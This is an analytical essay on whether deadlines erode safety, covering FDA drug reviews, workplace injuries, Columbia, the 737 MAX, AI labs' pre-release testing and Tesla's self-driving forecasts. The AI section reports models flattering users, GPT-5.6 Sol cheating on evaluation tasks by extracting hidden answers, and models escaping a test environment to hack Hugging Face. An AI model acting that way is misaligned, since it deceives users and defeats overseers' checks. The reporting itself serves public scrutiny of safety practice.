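US drug regulation comes close to a natural experiment on deadlines. In 1992 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to review 90% of applications by deadlines that its reviewers had not faced before. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, such as those for conditions with no good treatment, and twelve months, later cut to ten, for other drugs.

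The deadlines changed the timing of approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) reports that a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in its sixth month as in its fourth, and that approvals dropped sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak for drugs submitted before the deadlines existed.

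Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already examined whether the hurried approvals were less safe, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting a safety problem if the company later withdrew the drug for safety reasons or the FDA added a new boxed warning, its most serious kind. The FDA objected that the data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings, said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" itself, and published corrected figures.

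The FDA also published its own list of the affected drugs, and reported withdrawals and warnings separately. On that list, 5.7% of the drugs approved near a deadline were later withdrawn, compared with 2.7% of the others, and 11.4% received new warnings, compared with 8.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The last row of this table combines the FDA's two lists, counting each drug once, so that its figures can be compared with Carpenter's.

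| Source of the figures | Problems among 88 drugs approved near a deadline | Problems among 226 other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter's corrected data | 15% | 5% |
| The FDA's list, combined | 15% (13 drugs) | 10% (23 drugs) |

The two sides agree about the drugs approved near a deadline, but the FDA counted about twice as many problems among the others. On the FDA's figures, the gap between the two groups of drugs could easily be chance. The numbers are also very small, and the antibiotic Trovan accounts for two of the 13 because the FDA listed its two forms separately.

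Carpenter and colleagues tested this again in the 2011 paper with 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, its priority status, its novelty and the company's experience. For a drug approved near its deadline, the odds of a new boxed warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal estimate is based on very few cases and could be far from the true value. They suggested that the cause may be rushed work late in the review, when reviewers write the label and consult outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. A label that leaves out a risky dose or drug combination can make an otherwise good drug dangerous.

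Researchers at the FDA disputed this result too. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, said the paper had clear errors in its data and left out obvious alternative explanations. With corrected data, they found no robust or significant link. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs and again found that timing did not predict safety problems. Priority drugs, however, were 3.51 times as likely as others to get a new boxed warning. Doctors accept more risk in a drug for a serious disease, so researchers who don't properly adjust for this could mistake the drug's own risks for an effect of the deadline.

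The 2017 study covered only drugs submitted from late November 1997 onward. The argument had started with the 13 troubled near-deadline drugs on the FDA's earlier list, and eight of those were submitted too early to be included. The FDA may have learned to work to its deadlines in the meantime, or the early cluster may have been bad luck.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by a separate team, Downing, Shah and colleagues, followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.90 times as many safety problems (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The count included milder FDA safety communications as well as boxed warnings and withdrawals, which gave the team more events to analyze. Products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many problems, so the higher risk was associated with approval just before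 the deadline rather than with quick review in itself. This may be because some of the drugs approved near the deadline raised questions that the reviewers had run out of time to answer.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals around dates with no legal force. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in a sample from Europe and Asia, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and approvals in China, Japan and South Korea rose in the week before the Lunar New Year. Reviewers apparently prefer to finish pending applications before a break.

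Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Cohen and colleagues checked whether harder cases piled up at the end of the year, but drugs approved in December were no more novel or complex than others. Reports of side effects are a rough measure, since popular drugs attract more of them. But a regulator has no medical reason to finish a review before a holiday, so differences between the drugs are a less likely explanation for the extra reports.

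FDA researchers found no reliable link between deadlines and unsafe drugs, but outside researchers repeatedly found one using different data and different kinds of deadline. A modest effect seems more likely than none, though the early claims of a threefold or sevenfold difference look too high.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

A company can suffer badly if its earnings fall even slightly short of analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% after it missed by one cent. A company that is a little short near the end of the year can try to close the gap by getting more work out of its staff and spending less.

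*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines whether pressure to meet earnings forecasts leads to workplace injuries. Caskey and Ozel matched earnings data with the US workplace safety regulator's records of injuries at individual sites from 2002 to 2011. The sample covered 868 companies and 35,350 yearly records. They singled out companies that had met or barely beaten the forecast, because many of those had probably strained to do so.

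OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured or fell ill at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed their forecasts or beat them comfortably. After adjustment for other differences, injury rates were 5–15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and maintenance.

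The study compares the same kinds of companies in different periods, which is better than comparing a dangerous industry with a safe one, but the pressure was not randomly assigned. The study may also understate the effect, because companies that overworked their staff and still missed the forecast count among the comparison companies. An earnings target also differs from a launch date, because the reporting date is fixed for everyone and the pressure is on the amount earned. But both give managers a public target, and cutting safety work is an easy way to meet it.

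Outside attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies with more analyst coverage, particularly where internal controls are weak or few workers are unionized. Managers with more analysts on their earnings calls were also more likely to discuss safety. If both studies are right, a company is safest when outsiders watch it closely and it has no narrow target to reach.

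### Columbia and the February 2004 date

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch sixteen days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam. The Board also examined a date that was not directly related to Columbia's mission.

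NASA planned to launch a module called Node 2 on February 19, 2004, which would complete the core of the American part of the International Space Station. The station had gone far over budget, and the White House and Congress were using the launch date to judge whether NASA could manage the station. Meeting the date would take ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. NASA sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch in days, hours, minutes and seconds.

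In October 2002, foam from the same area of the tank had come off another shuttle, Atlantis, and hit one of its booster rockets. NASA ordered an analysis but did not classify the event as an anomaly it had to resolve before flying again. It launched two more shuttles, the second of which was Columbia, before the analysis was due.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The chair of the mission's management team looked for someone with a formal requirement for pictures, found nobody, and had one request canceled. NASA normally required proof that a situation was safe, but the accident investigation board concluded that the engineers had to prove this one was unsafe, which they could not do without pictures.

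The documents are good evidence that NASA's leaders cared a lot about the February date and that staff knew it. They also show that managers thought about later flights while considering the foam. In an email during the mission, the same chair called NASA's reasoning for continuing to fly after October "lousy". If the foam was a serious danger, the next flight would also have to wait.

No document shows that a manager refused pictures in order to protect the date. The board wrote that the date had influenced many decisions before the launch, but said only that it may well have influenced how managers handled the foam. Managers also had another reason to stay calm, because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights and all of them had come home. That record might have falsely reassured a manager with no deadline too, though she would have had less to lose by ordering the pictures.

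### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that it was too high. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. Its Democratic majority's staff published a final report in September 2020 that listed production pressure first among its themes.

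Boeing launched the MAX in 2011, after its rival Airbus began selling a more efficient version of the A320. The MAX entered service in May 2017, slightly ahead of the announced date.

The committee found plenty of evidence of schedule pressure. The program kept a countdown clock in a conference room. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who certified work on the regulator's behalf said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, warned that exhausted workers were making mistakes and urged his superiors to stop the production line, but Boeing kept it running. The company had also learned in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft, but it put off the repair until 2020 and kept delivering planes.

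These documents show that there was pressure more clearly than they show that it caused the crashes. Pierson was writing about the factory, while Indonesian investigators found that the faulty sensor in the first crash was a replacement part that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Letting MCAS depend on one sensor was a design decision, and no document in the report shows an engineer saying that a second sensor would take too long.

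A shortage of time can't be the main reason for one lapse, Boeing's failure to reconsider the assumption in its safety analysis that airline pilots would react within four seconds if MCAS activated by mistake. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The MAX wasn't certified until more than four years later.

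Financial incentives explain some of Boeing's decisions better than deadlines do. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch to the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to describe MCAS as a minor feature. Costs, sales promises and the schedule all favored the same decisions, and the committee could not measure how much each of them mattered. Because Boeing had also made commitments to customers about training, it might have made the same compromises even with another year to finish the plane.

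### What accident inquiries leave out

Before blaming schedule pressure for an accident, investigators need to know how many successful projects were under similar pressure. If four in five large engineering projects ran under heavy schedule pressure, four in five accidents would involve it even if it did no harm. NASA was working to a famous deadline when it landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, and three astronauts had died in a launchpad fire earlier in the same effort. Someone who studied only the fire would reach a very different view of deadlines from someone who studied only the landing.

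Inquiries can trace a canceled request or a postponed repair from one email to the next, so they show how pressure works in a particular organization better than data on 337 drugs can. The statistical studies are a better guide to how much difference pressure makes because they include the drugs that turned out fine and the companies where nobody was hurt. Most of these studies find some harm, though usually much less than the disasters would suggest.

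Delaying a drug's approval can also lead to deaths. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If a drug prevents 1,000 deaths a year, approving it 14 months sooner prevents nearly 1,200. ITIF, a think tank that favors faster innovation, likewise argues in *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) that quicker approval can save lives. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

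Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Their data do not include the patients whom the drugs helped, so they add that the rush could still benefit the public if regulators are normally too cautious. Even then, they point out, relaxing the standard only for drugs that happen to come up for approval in December would make little sense.

Safety work can also be late. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing began changing the MCAS software while airlines kept flying the plane. Boeing had not finished when a second plane crashed more than four months later. An earlier deadline for the new software might have saved the 157 people on board, if Boeing had tested it properly. Grounding the planes until the software was ready would have saved those people without rushing the work.

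## What has release pressure done to safety testing at AI companies?

AI companies have mostly chosen both when to release their models and which tests to run beforehand, so the executives who want an early launch also decide how much testing is enough. Boeing, by contrast, needed a regulator's certificate before airlines could fly the 737 MAX.

### What companies test before a release

Before it releases a powerful model, a company usually checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. It also checks whether the model misbehaves, such as by lying to users or ignoring restrictions, and has people try to get around the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's September flagship, covers these checks, along with tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group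 Apollo.

With enough computers, a company can test a model on thousands of questions or coding tasks in a few hours. Trials with people take longer. To find out whether a model helps amateurs with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and wait while both groups do the task. Outside evaluators also need time to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model. If they find a weakness, the company has to fix it and they have to test again.

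The model also keeps changing while people test it. Companies save versions called checkpoints during training, and the final one may not be ready until shortly before launch. Evaluators can then test an early checkpoint for a long time or the version customers will use for a short time. As with other products, delays in development leave less time for testing.

### GPT-4o in May 2024

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into one week. The model was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for testing models and deciding whether they are safe to release. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team felt pressure to hurry because the company's leaders had set a launch date in May. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing had begun.

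An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team said a week was long enough to complete the tests, but agreed that the timing had been "squeezed". He said the team decided afterwards not to do it that way again, and the company promised to allow more time in future.

The team had prepared for the short schedule. In April it agreed with senior executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. It also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. The fallback let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that had failed the tests, but it depended on the team being able to find any problem within a week.

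Some of the testing took place outside that week. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They started about two months before the launch and finished after it. OpenAI published the card on August 8, about three months after the launch.

Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the Post did not report that the tests had missed anything dangerous. The case is good evidence that the release date affected the testing, but not that customers were harmed. It may not have been an isolated case, since William Saunders, an engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

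### From months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut testing time from several months to days. The article relied on eight people familiar with the tests, and Goldbach (2025) reproduces most of it in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. Some testers had less than a week to test o3, a model designed for complex reasoning. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

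OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The efficiency gains could explain much of the difference. GPT-4's testers had to work out many of their methods as they went, and a search that took them two months might take days once automated. But nobody can automate the search for a capability they haven't thought of, so automation saves the least time on unexpected capabilities, which need the most time to find.

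Automation also doesn't explain why OpenAI left out some tests. It had committed to training special versions of its models, for example on virology data, to find out what a determined person could get from them. Such tests need expert staff and custom data. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and weaker model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for newer models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for these tests and that its reports were open about its methods.

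A former OpenAI employee also criticized the company for testing checkpoints and then releasing a different version. OpenAI called the checkpoints "basically identical" to the final models. The company can check that claim itself, but outsiders would need to test both versions.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. On May 2, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explained what had gone wrong.

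Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But the model had done well in the standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it, and later said this had been the wrong call.

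Poor judgment seems to have contributed more to this failure than a lack of time. The testers gave their warning early enough to act on, and OpenAI mentions no deadline in its account that prevented this. Another month of the same tests might have produced only more good scores. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to flattery. Asking users whether they liked the model was therefore a poor way to find the fault.

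Hurry may still have contributed indirectly, since a team with more time might have written the missing test months earlier. The explanation also comes from OpenAI, which may have found it less embarrassing to admit misreading the evidence than to admit rushing. OpenAI said that in future it would block a launch over problems with a model's behavior even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

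### Safety reports that came out late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental, but anyone could already use the model, and Google and other companies had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 and published its report six weeks later, on August 20. Before then, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not yet published the results.

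A company that publishes its safety report after launch may still have finished the tests beforehand and taken weeks to write them up. The delay would then keep information from the public for longer without making the model less safe. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it tested before or after the launch. A report released with the model at least shows that the company had some results by then.

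The practice had changed by 2026, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI dated its report on GPT-6 Astra September 3, the day it released the model, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on that model's release day in November. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

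People still disagree about what counts as a new model. In 2026 a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety evaluations. It argued that OpenAI charged much more for Pro, listed it separately for developers and presented it as a model in its own right. If Pro is the ordinary GPT-5.4 given more time to think, tests of the ordinary version cover some of the risk, but they would not show the effect of the extra thinking that customers pay for.

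### How long outside testers had in 2025 and 2026

Outside testers have often stated how much time they had. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do unaided, wrote that it got an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release in February 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects similar statements from companies' and testers' reports. The last row of this table comes from the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a group that tests models for biological risks.

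| Model and release | Outside tester | Time reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Access one week before release |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work done in one week |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access one week before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of testing |
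| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days of testing |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | Access 22 days before release |

Some rows count from first access to release and others count only the days of testing, so small differences mean little. The table also leaves out the companies' own tests. But testers at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, typically had one to four weeks in these two years, far less than the six months reported for GPT-4. Testing time did not clearly shrink or grow after the criticism of April 2025.

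In about three weeks of testing, SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI fixed before release. SecureBio received the model on October 26 and sent its first findings four days later. With the filters that check users' requests turned off, an early version rarely refused to help with SecureBio's test on evading screening, though previous models had refused more often. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every time. SecureBio received the updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault might never have reached the public, but the model now has a second layer of protection behind the filters.

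If SecureBio had received the model a week before the launch, OpenAI would have heard about the problem with three days left. It could then have postponed the launch, relied on the filters alone or made a hurried change that nobody outside the company would have had time to test.

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it needed better tests, and more time might not have helped much. The model tried to cheat on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had run in the same setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that its measurement of the model's abilities therefore depended heavily on how it detected and counted the cheating. Someone has to build better tests before the next model arrives.

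### When OpenAI let dates slip

OpenAI has sometimes delayed a release to do more testing. In the summer of 2025, it planned to release a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone could download. A week before the release date, Sam Altman postponed it for the second time, writing that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take, Samaa TV reported. He pointed out that the company can't take weights back once they are out. OpenAI had been able to withdraw the sycophantic update within days, so caution before launch mattered more for this model.

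The delays of 2026 were larger and began after an accident. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...* that some safety experts thought OpenAI's own rules might already have required it to pause development.

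On July 20 OpenAI shut down the system it used to run code during training, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI had paused much of its model development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a narrower pause. Some research resumed under the new controls, while the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

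A second slowdown began on August 7, this time because of a test result. OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra, its next flagship, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company never plans to release it. OpenAI therefore added safety tests and stopped internal work that did not meet the stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

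OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after August 7, the share of its chips working on reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Chips working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only around 2%, so the restrictions sharply slowed Astra-class work but left the overall amount of training almost unchanged. In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" by September, the month it had set a year before.

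The 59.2% may include some lost safety work. Most of the Astra-class training between July 20 and August 6 was for testing the new safety and security measures, so little ordinary training was left to cut. OpenAI said it was moving safety work to the more secure environments first, but it has not published how much of that work stopped in the meantime.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. The model went first to a limited set of organizations, and ordinary subscribers were to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had not announced a release date before the delay, so outsiders can't calculate how late the model was.

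OpenAI gave up more that month. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its makers intend. The next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17. If it replaced the shelved model, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer. The next day, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

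GPT-6.1 is the best evidence that a safety test can override a release date at OpenAI. The company had a finished model and a planned launch month, while rivals were selling strong models. The pause in July is weaker evidence because it came after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and almost any management would have paused to investigate.

### Delays at other companies

After disclosing security breaches of its own on July 30, 2026, Anthropic said it had stopped testing its models on cybersecurity problems (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It paused the tests themselves, since a model that practices hacking can do damage if it gets out of the test environment. A company in this position has to choose between knowing less about its model and taking a risk to find out more. Pressure to release makes the choice harder, because the model may go on sale before the tests are finished.

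Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares OpenAI's handling of Astra with Anthropic's earlier decision to restrict access to its Mythos model. Releasing a model in stages lets a company keep its date and still give people who defend computer systems some time to prepare. It helps less if the model misbehaves on its own, because that could happen with the first customers too.

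Governments caused some of the other interruptions. In mid-2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Trump administration ordered it to cut off access for foreign nationals, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI's models went through a nominally voluntary government review, which Altman called "not our preferred long term model" in a memo. These delays show governments' power over the companies and should not count as evidence of the companies' own caution.

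There is much less public evidence of this kind about Google and xAI. Most of the documented cases of hurried tests and postponed releases are from OpenAI, probably because more of its staff talk to reporters and because it published unusually detailed figures in 2026. This does not show that its rivals test more carefully or never delay releases.

### What companies may do if a rival goes first

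In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). Critics included Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, and keep its safeguards "more protective".

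Other companies had similar provisions. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures described there might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to pause by itself if its safeguards were inadequate.

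The reasoning behind such clauses has some force. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a careless rival's model, a company that holds back its own protects few people and loses customers to that rival. But this assumes that the second model adds little danger. Two models can have different weaknesses, so a criminal who fails with one may succeed with the other.

The clauses could also trigger each other. Companies keep their test plans private, so one might wrongly conclude that its rival has weak safeguards and lower its own. The rival would then have a real reason to lower its safeguards too. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective limits this if the company keeps it, but being only slightly better than the least careful company in the industry could satisfy that promise. The promise to announce any adjustment is more useful to outsiders because they could check it.

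If AI companies slowed down together, they could no longer use competition as an excuse for rushing safety testing. Siddiqui (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September 2026 Altman discussed with staff whether OpenAI could coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. A slower race would also have suited OpenAI commercially, since it was short of computing power and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and that the companies' safety frameworks should become mandatory and have outside enforcement. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that this is in tension with Pachocki's view that the need for defenses was the strongest reason to keep training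 much smarter models quickly.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders mostly hear about shortened safety tests from unhappy employees, and about delayed releases from the companies themselves. Both sources are selective. Employees who thought a week of testing was enough have little reason to talk to the press, and a company would rather attribute a delay to safety than to a model that might disappoint customers. A count of public cases therefore can't show how often companies put release dates ahead of testing.

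An outsider judging a particular launch would want to know the planned date, the day the final checkpoint was ready, and which tests the company dropped or shortened in between. System cards include test results but seldom this history. OpenAI's leaders can also reject recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards, without anyone outside the company knowing. A committee of the board oversees those decisions, but its members are also responsible for the company.

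Even independent testers are not entirely free to describe what they found. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published summary. METR disclosed this at the top of the page, which helps readers allow for it, but they can't see what METR would have written without these restrictions.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would become safety cases, the detailed arguments that engineers in aviation and nuclear power must make before operating something dangerous. This would put the burden of proof back on the people who want to go ahead. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working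 on the rules, so its executives could for now continue a run, or keep a launch date, without a full safety case.

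## How accurate have executives' dates for AI been?

Executives often name dates both for releasing a model and for when it will be able to do a given job, though a company can choose only the release date. Scoring such a date requires the speaker's words, the day of the statement and a result that both sides would accept. Self-driving cars are a good place to start, because people can usually agree on whether a car needs someone watching the road, and because Elon Musk has been naming dates for them for more than ten years.

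### Tesla's self-driving cars

Musk predicted dates for self-driving Teslas about twenty times between October 2015 and January 2024. Only one of those predictions came true, and it was about software that a driver still had to supervise. His predictions since then have a more mixed record.

The table lists nine of the dates with their delay ratios (actual time divided by announced time). For predicted events that had not happened by December 5, 2026, the ratio is a minimum and is still rising. In the industry's terms, a Level 4 car drives itself in certain areas or conditions, and a Level 5 car drives itself anywhere a person could drive.

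| Statement | What Musk expected | Promised for | Result by December 5, 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | About December 2017 | Not in any car that customers own | Over 5 |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | About 1,300, by one outside count | Over 4 |
| July 2020 | Basic Level 5 functions | December 2020 | Not achieved | Over 13 |
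| August 2022 | Self-driving "in wide release" in the US | December 2022 | All North American buyers had supervised software by November 2022 | Under 1, if supervised driving counts |
| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 | December 2023 | First rides without a safety monitor in January 2026 | Over 5 |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | December 2025 | Texas in January 2026, California not yet | About 1.05 for Texas, over 1.7 for California |
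| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | Opened in June with safety monitors, some cars without them from January 2026 | Over 2 |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population | December 2025 | Eight metropolitan areas without safety drivers | Over 3 |
| January 2026 | Start of production of the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel | April 2026 | Started in April, very slowly | About 1 |

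Musk sounded surer of some dates than others, but his confidence was a poor guide to whether he would meet them. In February 2019 he said that cars would drive themselves from parking lot to destination that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." He missed that date, and he also missed one he gave in July 2023, when he conceded, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time."

Elon Musk's record also fits badly with his claim that he picks deadlines he has about a 50% chance of meeting. Between 2015 and 2023 he named every year from 2017 to 2023 as the one in which Teslas would reach full autonomy or something close to it. If he had an even chance each year, and the years were independent, the probability of missing all seven would be about 1 in 128. The real probability would be higher because one unsolved problem could make him miss every date, but he also had six chances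 to learn from earlier misses.

His more recent dates look better, but this may be because the event has come closer rather than because he has become a better forecaster. Suppose someone predicts every year that a product is one year away, and it arrives after ten years. Her first forecast has a delay ratio of 10, her second has a ratio of 9, and her last is exactly right, even though her forecasting hasn't improved.

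### What Tesla's service could do in late 2026

By early December 2026, Tesla was running robotaxis at all hours without a safety driver or monitor in five metropolitan areas in Texas and three in Florida. In the San Francisco area, every Tesla robotaxi still had a safety driver. Tesla had removed the monitors from some Austin cars in January, but it seems to have done so for the whole Austin fleet only by August, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026).

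Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that in October most of the service areas covered small parts of their cities, and the cars kept to slow routes and largely avoided highways. "FSD" stands for Full Self-Driving.

How far Tesla's cars have driven without supervision is unclear. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*) and reported nearly 2 million in October. On December 2 it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, which may include supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). They probably do, because otherwise the unsupervised total would have grown fivefold in about two months.

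People who own a Tesla still have to supervise it when it drives itself. In October Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Even then, it would work only where Tesla's robotaxis already operate, and owners would have to add their cars to Tesla's fleet. In July 2025 Musk had said that owners would "confidently" be able to add their cars in 2026. He had also predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of 2026, more than a thousand times as many as were in the robotaxi fleet in early December.

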